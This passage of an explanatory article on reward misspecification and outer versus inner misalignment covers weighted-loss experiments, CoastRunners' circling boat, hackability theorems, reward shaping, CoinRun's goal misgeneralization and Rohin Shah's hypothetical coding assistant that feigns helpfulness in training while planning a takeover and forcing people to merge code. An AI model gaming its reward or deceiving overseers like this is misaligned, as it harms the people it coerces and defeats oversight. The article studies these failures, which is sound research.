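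In each case they compared two procedures. "Weighted training" used the 99-to-1 loss from the start. The other procedure trained on the ordinary loss, then multiplied each predicted probability by the weight of its class and rescaled the results to add up to one. With two classes and a 9-to-1 weighting, this adjustment is the formula 9p/(1 + 8p) from the example above. The researchers scored both procedures on new images using the weighted loss, which only weighted training had optimized. They also measured classification utility, which credits each correct answer in proportion to the weight of its class. The table shows averages over five runs.

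| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss: weighted training | Weighted loss: adjusted afterwards | Utility: weighted training | Utility: adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (cloudy areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
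| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Training without the costs and adjusting for them afterwards gave a lower weighted loss in every case than training with them. The reduction was 7 per cent for pneumonia and 27 per cent for cats. In every case except infiltration, the worst of the five runs adjusted afterwards had a lower loss than the best of the five trained with the costs. In a further test that weighted diseases in proportion to their rarity, adjusting afterwards lowered the loss by about 4 per cent.

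The effect on decisions was smaller. Utility rose by about 6 per cent for pneumonia and not at all for cardiomegaly or infiltration, because many changes in a predicted probability do not change the decision. The table shows each run at the point in training where it scored best on the test images, so the absolute figures make both procedures look somewhat better than they are. This can't explain the pneumonia result, because the adjusted model had the lower weighted loss throughout training.

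Without the adjustment, the ordinary model did worse on pneumonia than the model trained with weighting. It had learned more about the images, but its raw predictions did not reflect how bad each mistake would be.

### Why the weights can get in the way

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things that a loss influences: which prediction to make, given what the model can already tell about an image, and how much the loss falls when the model learns to tell more. The weights have the right effect on the prediction, but they can also flatten the loss, so that learning to distinguish between patients lowers it less. They describe this in terms of the machine's "incentives", though they say that the model only behaves as if it worked in two steps. In literal terms, gradient descent makes smaller changes where the loss is flatter.

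The 9-to-1 example shows the size of this effect, using natural logarithms and weights of 1.8 and 0.2, which average one. Suppose the model cannot yet distinguish two equally common groups of patients, one with a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia and the other with an 80 per cent chance. Learning to tell them apart lowers the ordinary loss by 0.193 but the weighted loss by only 0.073. With 99-to-1 weights, the weighted loss falls by just 0.008.

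The weighted loss can arguably neglect this distinction, since doctors would treat both groups anyway. Near the cut-off, it has a slight advantage. Splitting patients with an average risk of 10 per cent into groups at 2 and 18 per cent lowers the weighted loss by 0.044, compared with 0.040 for the ordinary loss. But a network may need to learn what pneumonia looks like from the large differences before it can make finer distinctions among doubtful cases. Autor and colleagues allow that weighting might help where the early learning is very easy. Weighted training did worse in their experiments, but the experiments do not isolate flattening as the cause.

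### When weighting helps

Finocchiaro and colleagues found cases where putting the costs into the loss works better. They trained simple linear models on 500 examples at a time, repeating each experiment 100 times. On a German credit dataset where one kind of mistake cost five times as much as the other, the ordinary loss gave an average cost of 0.796. The average cost was 0.685 with a search for a better cut-off and 0.627 with weighted training.

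Using the costs in training can help a linear model with two inputs because it can only separate the classes with a straight line. Changing the cut-off moves the line without changing its slope, so if the best line for unequal costs has a different slope, the model has to learn it during training. A more flexible model can bend its boundary, and the advantage of using the costs in training shrank when Finocchiaro and colleagues switched to a four-layer network. On their two datasets with three classes, weighted log loss gave no clear improvement even for linear models.

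Other comparisons are also mixed. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) tested several ways of using a separate cost for each example in training. None consistently beat the ordinary loss on real data, although cost-aware training clearly helped on a synthetic dataset. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) examines retraining only the last layer of a network, and finds that weighting gives a lower error rate on the worse-performing class when the classes overlap moderately, but a higher one when they are far apart. Autor and colleagues also report that an earlier two-class study of pneumonia alone found the same effect as theirs, but much smaller. The 27 per cent improvement on cats is therefore a poor guide to what a hospital should expect from a yes-or-no test.

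Weighting also has a practical argument in its favor. According to *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025), cut-offs that developers choose after training are often unstable, whereas a weighted model can often use 0.5. The instability matters most when developers have to search for a cut-off in a small dataset. If the model's probabilities are accurate and developers know the costs, they can calculate the cut-off without a search, as in the pneumonia example. They have to correct inaccurate probabilities first.

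So a loss that leaves out the designers' priorities is sometimes better for training a model to serve those priorities, and a mismatch between a loss and the designers' intentions is not always a fault to remove. This is consistent with Turner's claim that a reward need not encode a goal. The ordinary log loss can work because the model still estimates how likely each patient is to be ill, and doctors can apply their priorities to that estimate. If they later decide that a missed case is only four times as bad as a false alarm, they can raise the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.2 without retraining the model. Moving the cut-off would not have fixed the hospital's cost score, which tended to rank Black patients below equally ill white patients, because the order would have stayed the same.

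## A boat-racing game and the comparison of reward functions

A reward function can rank policies in the wrong order, just as the hospital's cost model did with patients. The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what happened when researchers trained a reinforcement-learning system on those points.

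The boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was still 20 per cent higher on average than human players' scores, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

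OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The learning algorithm was not at fault, since it had found a policy that scored well. The score may even be reasonable for human players, since nearly all of them try to finish the race anyway. As with the hospital's model, whether there is a mismatch depends on the purpose.

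### Ranking policies on paper

Researchers can find this fault without training a boat, by comparing the game's score with a second reward function that expresses what they wanted. The second function is usually called the true reward, and the one used in training is called the proxy. A policy's return, J, is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, for which

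J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward function and a true reward function are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return J₁ and lowers the true return J₂. If no such pair of policies exists, the two reward functions are unhackable.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose each target is worth 25 points, and a boat that races properly hits 40 of them, while one that circles until time runs out hits 48. Suppose also that the researchers value a quick finish at 10, a late finish at 5 and no finish at 0.

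| Policy | Game score | Score with a 500-point bonus for finishing | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish quickly | 1,000 | 1,500 | 10 |
| Circle for a while, then finish late | 1,150 | 1,650 | 5 |
| Circle until time runs out | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |

Switching from finishing quickly to circling raises the score from 1,000 to 1,200 and lowers the true return from 10 to 0, so the two reward functions are hackable. The obvious repair, a bonus for finishing, puts endless circling last, but a boat that circles for a while and finishes late still outscores one that finishes quickly. The hard part is thinking of the lagoon, since the arithmetic after that is trivial.

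Hackability is a relation between two reward functions in a given environment. Neither policy in the comparison has to exist or have goals. A fixed list of steering commands would count as a policy, and it makes no difference whether the trained boat aims at its score. If outer misalignment means hackability, it can therefore exist without an agent in the stricter sense, although the definition assumes that something will act.

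### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room has a true reward of 1. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it uncleaned, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. Rewarding only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because it then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

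Ignoring differences between rooms can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (true value 2.5) above the kitchen alone (true value 3).

Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. The first proxy gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on 40 per cent of days has a proxy return of 0.4 and a true return of 1.4. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, has a proxy return and a true return of 0.5. The proxy ranks the second robot higher, although that robot does much less of the work.

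Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same return, they rank all the policies in the set identically. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, that every state is reachable, and that rewards do not depend on what happened earlier. It makes no other assumption about how actions lead from one state to another.

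The set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) meets the condition, as does the set of nearly deterministic policies. The set of policies whose return is within some fixed margin of the best possible also meets it, so considering only good policies does not avoid the problem.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

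where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy does so, with later visits counting for less. Each reward function is then like a tilted plane over the space of possible visit counts. If two planes tilt in different directions, some small step goes uphill on one and downhill on the other. An open set of policies has room for that step. With a finite list of policies the step may lead to nothing on the list, which is how the first robot's proxy could be safe.

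Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of policies, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without treating them all as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out a small gap in this result, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line.

"Aligned" is therefore an almost useless description of a reward if it means that the reward never scores the worse of two policies higher. Over all stochastic policies, the only rewards that qualify are those that reproduce the true ranking exactly and trivial ones that score every policy the same, such as a reward of zero for everything. Requiring an exact match in ranking is close to the requirement Hubinger dropped, that a loss equal the intended goal up to constants. Skalse and colleagues also conclude that if the true reward expresses everything people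 value, a reward for a narrow task such as washing dishes will be hackable with respect to it, however carefully it is written.

They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts cases where a policy has low proxy return and very high true return, such as a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider very unlikely. They suggest counting a pair of policies only if the true returns differ by more than some margin, or weighting pairs by how likely training is to come across them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but restricts the set of policies to two, a reference policy and an optimal policy for the repaired reward. A guarantee for two policies is much easier to get, but it doesn't cover any other policy that training might produce.

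The training environment can also cause a wrong ranking, even if the reward function is perfect. Developers often train in a simulator, and a simulated boat might turn more tightly than a real one, so a policy of cutting corners might win in simulation but run a real boat aground. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models of an environment exploitable if, under the same reward, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If policies may change their behaviour over time, any two models that rank them differently are exploitable, unless one of the models gives every policy the same return.

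### Different numbers, same ranking

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* why the numerical difference between two reward functions is not a reliable measure of misalignment. Doubling every reward can change the numbers a lot without changing the ranking of any two policies. Conversely, a reward of 0.001 for finishing a race and a penalty of 0.001 for finishing it differ by only 0.002, but they rank the policies in opposite orders.

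Designers can also add rewards without changing which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for progress to help a system learn. They proved that a certain kind of addition is always safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

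R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which each further step of delay reduces the worth of a reward.

Suppose a boat can circle from the start line to a first buoy, then a second buoy, then back to the start. The potentials at these three points are 0, 10 and 20, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Reaching the first buoy earns an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Reaching the second earns 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, and returning to the start subtracts 20. Discounted to the start of the lap, these rewards are 9, 7.2 and −16.2, which add up to zero, so the boat gains nothing from the extra rewards however many laps it completes. If the designer had instead given a flat 10 points for reaching each buoy, one lap would be worth 19 after discounting, and every further lap would add more.

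The intermediate terms cancel in the same way along any route. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total change in return after T steps as γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(initial state). The first term vanishes in an endless task with discounting, and the second is the same for every policy that starts in the same place. If the race stops after a fixed time, the first term can matter, because a boat at the second buoy when time runs out keeps the reward it gained by getting there. The designer therefore has to set the potential to zero wherever a race can end.

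Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, any change to the reward that is not potential-based can alter the best policy in some environment, so a designer must know more about the environment to be sure that the change is harmless. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that made circling the best policy because it was not potential-based. This explains why circling was rewarded, but it implies that the points supplemented an original reward. In OpenAI's account, the points were the reward, and the goal of finishing existed only in people's understanding of the game.

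Rescaling and shaping are almost the only changes to a reward function that preserve its ranking of all policies. The STARC paper adds one more, moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. For example, an action that always gives a reward of 10 can instead give 20 half the time and 0 otherwise. STARC metrics remove these harmless differences before measuring how far apart two reward functions are. The resulting distance sets upper and lower limits on how much true return optimizing the proxy could lose in the worst case. But computing the distance requires the true reward function, and designers who could write that down would normally train on it instead.

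### A small distortion with a large effect

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show that a reward function can be close to the true one and still produce the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three states. The system spends most of its time in a common state, where it receives no reward. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of success. If it succeeds, the system reaches an "instrumental goal", which is useful only as a means to something else and gives a reward of −1 for each time step spent there. From there the system can stay or move on to the "terminal goal", which gives a large reward M. It then returns to the common state.

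When M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a system that always moves on spends, on average, 100 of every 102 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two. It earns (100 − 1)/102, or about 0.97 per step. A system that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

The proxy reward differs from the true reward in one number. It gives M/20, or 5, for the instrumental goal instead of −1. Under the proxy, moving on averages 105/102, or about 1.03, per step, while staying gives 5 per step. Staying is therefore the best policy under the proxy, even though it is the worst under the true reward.

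The result depends on the environment as well as the reward. If ε is 0.1, a full cycle takes only 12 steps on average, so moving on earns 8.75 per step in proxy reward, which is more than staying earns. The best policy under the proxy is then also the best under the true reward. Staying earns more proxy reward only when attempts to leave succeed less than one time in 19. The two reward functions are still hackable when ε is 0.1, because staying at the instrumental goal scores higher than waiting in the common state under the proxy but not under the true reward. A reward can therefore fail Skalse and colleagues' test while passing a test like Hubinger's, which considers only optimal models.

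Marklund and colleagues' general result covers proxies that mix the true reward with some fraction of a state's value. The value measures how good the prospects are from that state, including rewards still to come. With ε at 0.01, the instrumental goal's value is about 97 higher than the common state's, almost as much as the terminal goal's, which is about 99 higher. However small the fraction mixed in, the best policy under the proxy earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. In the example above, just over 2 per cent is enough.

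People can introduce this distortion without meaning to. OpenAI suggested that a small amount of human feedback might have stopped its boat from circling. A common way to use such feedback is to show people pairs of short clips and fit a reward function to their choices. The standard method assumes that people choose the clip in which the system earned more reward. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. People would prefer a clip of the robot moving towards the treasure to one of it moving away, even though the robot earns no reward in either.

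Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves from the same state and judge each move by the value of the state it leads to, the standard method learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. This happens even with unlimited data because the recorded answers, like the hospital's labels, measure the wrong thing.

In an extended version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues connect this to earlier experiments with Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. A system trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The researchers note that their proof covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of the distortion to be too restrictive for real learned rewards.

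Rewarding a high-value state is different from rewarding an increase in value. If the designer uses a state's value as its potential in the shaping formula, the system gets extra reward for reaching the ladder but none for staying there. The extended version notes a related result by Knox and colleagues, that a reward based on how much worse an action is than the best one available leaves the best policies unchanged. But in their experiments, systems trained on learned approximations of that reward did poorly.

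### Scoring a reward against human rankings

A measure that needs the true reward function is no use to a designer who cannot write one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, instead ask a person to rank examples of behaviour and check how well the reward function agrees. They call their measure the trajectory alignment coefficient, a trajectory being a record of what a system did and what happened. It equals

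(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs that only the reward function scores as tied, and Y those that only the person does. A coefficient of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

Their driving example has a reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky style of driving that arrives safely 90 per cent of the time and crashes otherwise has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks risky driving above staying parked, whereas most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A crash penalty larger than 90 would raise the coefficient to 1.

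Rescaling does not change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping in endless tasks if the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. However, the coefficient depends heavily on which trajectories people see. Suppose somebody ranks three recordings of ordinary boat races, in which the faster boats also hit more targets. The game's score matches all three pairwise comparisons, so its coefficient is 1. If we add a recording of the circling boat, which the score ranks first and the person ranks last, three comparisons match and three conflict, so the coefficient drops to 0. For this reason, Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting qualitatively different behaviour, for example from systems partly trained on different rewards.

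In a test of the coefficient, 11 people who had studied or worked with reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid game in which a character has to find food and water. They picked the reward function that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient and 93 per cent of the time with it. The "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the game's own measure of success, so the study did not test what happens when a human expert is inconsistent or mistaken.

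In a follow-up that used a real person's judgments, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six of them saw the coefficient, and systems trained on their reward functions landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The size of the difference is very uncertain because so few people took part, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points.

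The practitioners still adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average. The researchers therefore also built a loss function from a smooth version of the coefficient, so that gradient descent could fit a reward directly to people's rankings. In three standard simulated tasks, this loss did as well as or better than the usual one for learning from preferences, though it still depends on which trajectories people compared.

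### What the comparisons assume about the optimizer

These methods answer different questions partly because they make different assumptions about how training searches for a policy.

| Comparison | What it requires | Assumption about the optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Hackability | True reward, environment and a set of policies | It might move between any two policies in the set |
| STARC distance | True reward and environment | None, since the limit on losses covers the worst case |
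| Marklund and colleagues' theorem | True reward and environment | It finds the best policy under the proxy |
| Trajectory alignment coefficient | Human rankings of some trajectories | None, but it covers only the behaviour people compared |

The worst case may be rare. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite an empirical study in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) generated many small environments, gave each a true reward and a series of increasingly distant proxies, and computed policies that pursued the proxy more and more strictly. In 19.3 per cent of their experiments, the true return ended up lower than it had been at some earlier point. That percentage depends on the random environments and rewards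 they chose, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens in boat-racing games or chatbots.

Their explanation again uses visit counts. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and training moves the policy through it in roughly the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, both returns rise at first. Then the policy reaches a face and has to slide along it, which may lower the true return. The risk is greater when the angle between the two rewards is larger, and it grows as optimization continues. Stopping early is therefore better for some proxies, and Karwowski and colleagues give a stopping rule that provably avoids the drop.

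This explanation assumes that the optimizer keeps finding improvements. Real learning algorithms may never find them, which is why designers use shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes rare and delayed rewards as central obstacles to efficient learning. A reward of 1 for finishing the boat race and 0 otherwise would rank finishing above circling. But if the boat never finished during training, every policy it tried would earn zero, and the algorithm would have no basis for changing its policy. Even if the boat did learn to finish, what it learned might fail on a different course. Adding a potential-based reward for progress would not change the ranking of policies, but it could determine whether the boat ever learned to finish.

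## The CoinRun agent and the problem of assigning a failure to the reward

A reward function can rank policies correctly and still train a system that does the wrong thing. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward.

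### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. Each level had a coin worth 10 points, which always lay beside the wall at the end. The researchers then tested the network on levels with the coin in a random place. The network still dodged enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

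A character that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the success rate means little without a comparison. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may reflect only the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent kept jumping against the end wall while the coin was visible behind the agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that its own CoinRun agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was made invisible.

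The reward function does not seem to be at fault. In training, it gave 10 points only when the character collected a coin, as the designers wanted. It would not have rewarded the bad behaviour in the test levels either, since running past the coin earns nothing. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the circling boat scored very highly. Langosco and colleagues use this difference to distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. In specification gaming, the system scores well in a way the designers did not want. In goal misgeneralization, a system trained on correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations and scores badly.

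The training levels are a more likely cause of the failure than the reward function. In those levels, going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward, and going to the end was apparently easier to learn. Two groups improved the agent's behaviour by changing where the coin appeared in training, without changing the reward function. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the training coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

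Armstrong and colleagues fixed the problem differently, using their company's proprietary algorithm. It compared the training data with images from 50 test levels, without any rewards from those levels, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. Both fitted the training data, so a person had to pick one, which they could do by looking at two pictures. After further training on the coin reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels.

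### A coding assistant that forces people to click "merge"

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah describes an imaginary case that is much harder to classify. Developers train an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Human programmers check each one and merge it if it is useful, and the system receives a reward for each merge. The programmers never make a mistake during training. Once in use, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

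Shah also wrote a version with deception. The training is the same, and the programmers still judge every pull request correctly, but the system has noticed that it is in training. It writes useful code to make people think it is helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers whether each story was an example of outer or inner misalignment. Most called the original story outer, and almost everyone called the version with deception inner. These answers are hard to reconcile because the version with deception only adds detail to the original. If that detail makes the failure clearly inner, the original should be at least ambiguous.

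Shah guessed that the researchers had classified the stories by what they described, since the original describes the training process and the other version describes the system's thinking. They may also have assumed that deliberate deception is always an inner failure. Somebody could consistently give both answers by assuming that deception was an unlikely explanation of the original story, but Shah doubted that many people had reasoned this way. One reader replied that this was roughly what he had done. The survey was small and informal, but it suggests that researchers' first impressions of these terms are unreliable. People changed their minds quickly once they discussed it, so they may do better with time to think.

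Part of the confusion may be about how much a reward for a narrow job has to cover. If a reward for writing code should also penalize imprisoning people, this reward has a serious gap. But one could also argue that it only needs to judge code, and that the system should have learned not to imprison anyone from the rest of its training. The question doesn't arise in CoinRun, because the designers care about nothing in the game except the coin.

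### Where the blame falls

One way to assign the failure is to compare three objectives that Shah and colleagues distinguish: the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind; the design objective, which they use to build the system; and the revealed objective, which best describes what the system does. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is outer misalignment, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is inner misalignment. In CoinRun, the ideal and design objectives are both to get the coin, but the revealed objective is to go right, so the failure is inner misalignment.

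The coding assistant's design objective is less clear. The failure is inner if the objective is to write code that programmers judge useful, which the farms violate, and outer if it is to get programmers to click "merge", which the farms achieve. The training data fit both objectives because nobody was forcing the programmers to click. Shah and colleagues tell an earlier version of the story, in which the system steals billions of dollars and bribes people to merge its code. They treat clicks as an unintended goal that the system learned, so they classify the failure as goal misgeneralization.

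Even a simple game can leave the design objective unclear. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is a failure if the designers wanted lines, but not if they wanted yellow things. The original reward was for yellow lines, so it does not determine which of the two objects the agent should prefer.

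Ngo's first framing in *Outer vs inner misalignment* has a similar difficulty. He suggests calling a failure outer if the original reward function would give the bad behaviour a high reward in the new environment, and inner if it would not. But he concedes that there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function to a very different environment.

A second approach looks only at the feedback the system received on its training data. The failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if it was good but the system still generalized badly. Judged by the system's outputs, the feedback was good in CoinRun and in both versions of the coding story, so all these failures are inner.

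The answer changes if good feedback must also account for the system's reasons. In the version with deception, the programmers rewarded useful code that the system had written to trick them, so their feedback was bad and the failure is outer. The original story does not give the system's reasons, so it is ambiguous. By this stricter standard, CoinRun's feedback was arguably bad too, since the agent got 10 points for reaching a coin it may have reached only because it was running to the end. To avoid this, the designers would need a reward that depends on what happens inside the network.

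Ngo's root-cause test classifies a failure by how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent it. The failure is outer if correcting a few of the rewards would have been enough, and inner if the learning method tends so strongly towards the misbehaviour that changing the rewards would hardly help.

CoinRun had no wrong rewards to correct, which suggests an inner failure. However, the agent's tendency to ignore the coin cannot have been very strong if moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced that tendency. The easiest thing to change was the set of levels, and Ngo's test has no separate category for that. CoinRun is an outer failure under Wentworth's definition, which covers the levels as well as the reward, but not under Hubinger's 2020 definition.

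Shah's stories do not include the information needed to apply the test to the coding assistant. A few penalties for pressuring programmers might have prevented the farms, or the system might only have learned to hide its plans. Ngo admits that the answer depends on what developers can reward. If they learn to base rewards on a network's internal activity, they could trace more failures to rewards they should have given. He considers this an advantage because mistakes in the rewards are easier to see and fix. Shah thinks the test matches people's intuitions better than the other approaches, but objects that many failures have no single root cause.

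| Test | CoinRun | Coding assistant, original story | Coding assistant, with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare ideal, design and revealed objectives | Inner | Depends on whether the design objective is useful code or clicks | Same as the original story |
| Judge training feedback by outputs | Inner | Inner | Inner |
| Judge training feedback by outputs and reasons | Arguably outer | Ambiguous | Outer |
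| How far would the rewards have to change? | Inner, but changing a few levels helps | Unclear | Unclear |

### Rewards that nobody gave

One of Shah's readers raised a more basic objection to comparing objectives, and Shah agreed with it. Training changes a model only through the rewards it actually receives, so the reward it would have received in some other situation cannot explain why the model failed.

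Suppose two teams train networks on CoinRun with the same starting parameters, levels and random choices. One team's reward function gives 10 points for collecting the coin, and the other's gives 10 points for reaching the end of the level. Because the coin is always at the end, both networks receive the same rewards at the same moments. Gradient descent therefore makes the same changes to both, and the teams finish with identical networks.

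Both networks run past the coin when it moves. If both teams wanted the agent to get coins, comparing objectives makes the first team's failure inner and the second team's outer, although nobody could tell the two networks apart. The classification depends on a difference between two pieces of code, and that difference never affected the training.

That difference would matter only if training continued on levels where the coin had been moved. The second team's reward function would then keep rewarding the mistake, while the first team's would not.

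Ngo considers systems that keep learning while in use. He suggests calling a failure outer misalignment if better rewards during use could have changed the system's goals quickly enough to prevent a catastrophe. If the goals are very resistant to new rewards, then the rewards given during use are not mainly to blame. He accepts that there is no sharp line between a system that changes after 10 updates and one that needs 100,000.

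Shah and colleagues' experiment with a tree-chopping game shows why speed matters. The agent earned a reward for each tree it chopped, and trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down almost all the trees and earned very little for a long time before learning to leave some standing. The reward function stayed the same throughout and eventually produced the right behaviour. In another version, trees could not grow back once they were all gone. The agent still cut them all down, and further learning could not undo the damage.

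### Does the CoinRun agent have a goal?

The published definitions of "goal misgeneralization" don't require a system to have goals in the sense the term seems to imply. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a policy's behaviour: that the policy is pursuing some reward, and that it is a "device" following a fixed rule. They count the policy as goal-directed if its behaviour is more likely under the first.

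The researchers tried this in a small grid world. One simulated policy kept going to where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. Another wandered at random when its starting position changed, and its probability was only 0.07. They warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it depends on which goals one considers plausible in advance.

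Shah and colleagues' definition requires only that the behaviour can be described as performing some task well, not that the system internally represents a goal or desires to pursue it. They apply it to a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because all the wolves in its training pictures had snow around them. Like the cow detector, this classifier is not an agent in the stricter sense.

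Ngo's definition of a goal is more demanding because it requires an internal representation strongly linked to how the policy values different outcomes. The CoinRun network did estimate values, using a "critic" that Langosco and colleagues trained alongside the policy. The critic predicts future reward and helps to train the policy. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference.

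The policy did not follow these estimates closely. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. A policy that pursued what the critic valued would have stopped before the wall or come back. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. It is hard to say which of these is the agent's goal, or whether it has a goal in Ngo's sense at all.

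If the policy has no goals, Ngo would say that it is neither aligned nor misaligned. The reward function can still be misspecified. For example, Armstrong and colleagues' script, which just moves right in various ways, certainly has no goals. Suppose the designers want the script to collect coins but use the second team's reward for reaching the end. The script gets 10 points if it jumps over a coin and reaches the end, but nothing if it collects a coin and dies before the end. The designers would prefer the second run, so the reward function is misspecified.

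### Keeping or dropping the words

Shah advises against sorting failures into outer and inner. He accepts that some cases are clear, such as CoastRunners (specification gaming) and CoinRun (goal misgeneralization), but thinks many are not. He finds the distinction more useful for planning, where developers can decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that provides it, and then search for new situations in which the system would still behave badly. Even then, he would rather talk about feedback quality, data distribution, and what the model knows that its overseers do not.

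In these terms, the CoinRun agent received good feedback, but its training levels had too little variety. In the version of the coding story with deception, the feedback on the code was good, but the system knew about a plan that the programmers didn't know about. Both descriptions suggest what to fix without requiring us to decide what the reward "really" was.

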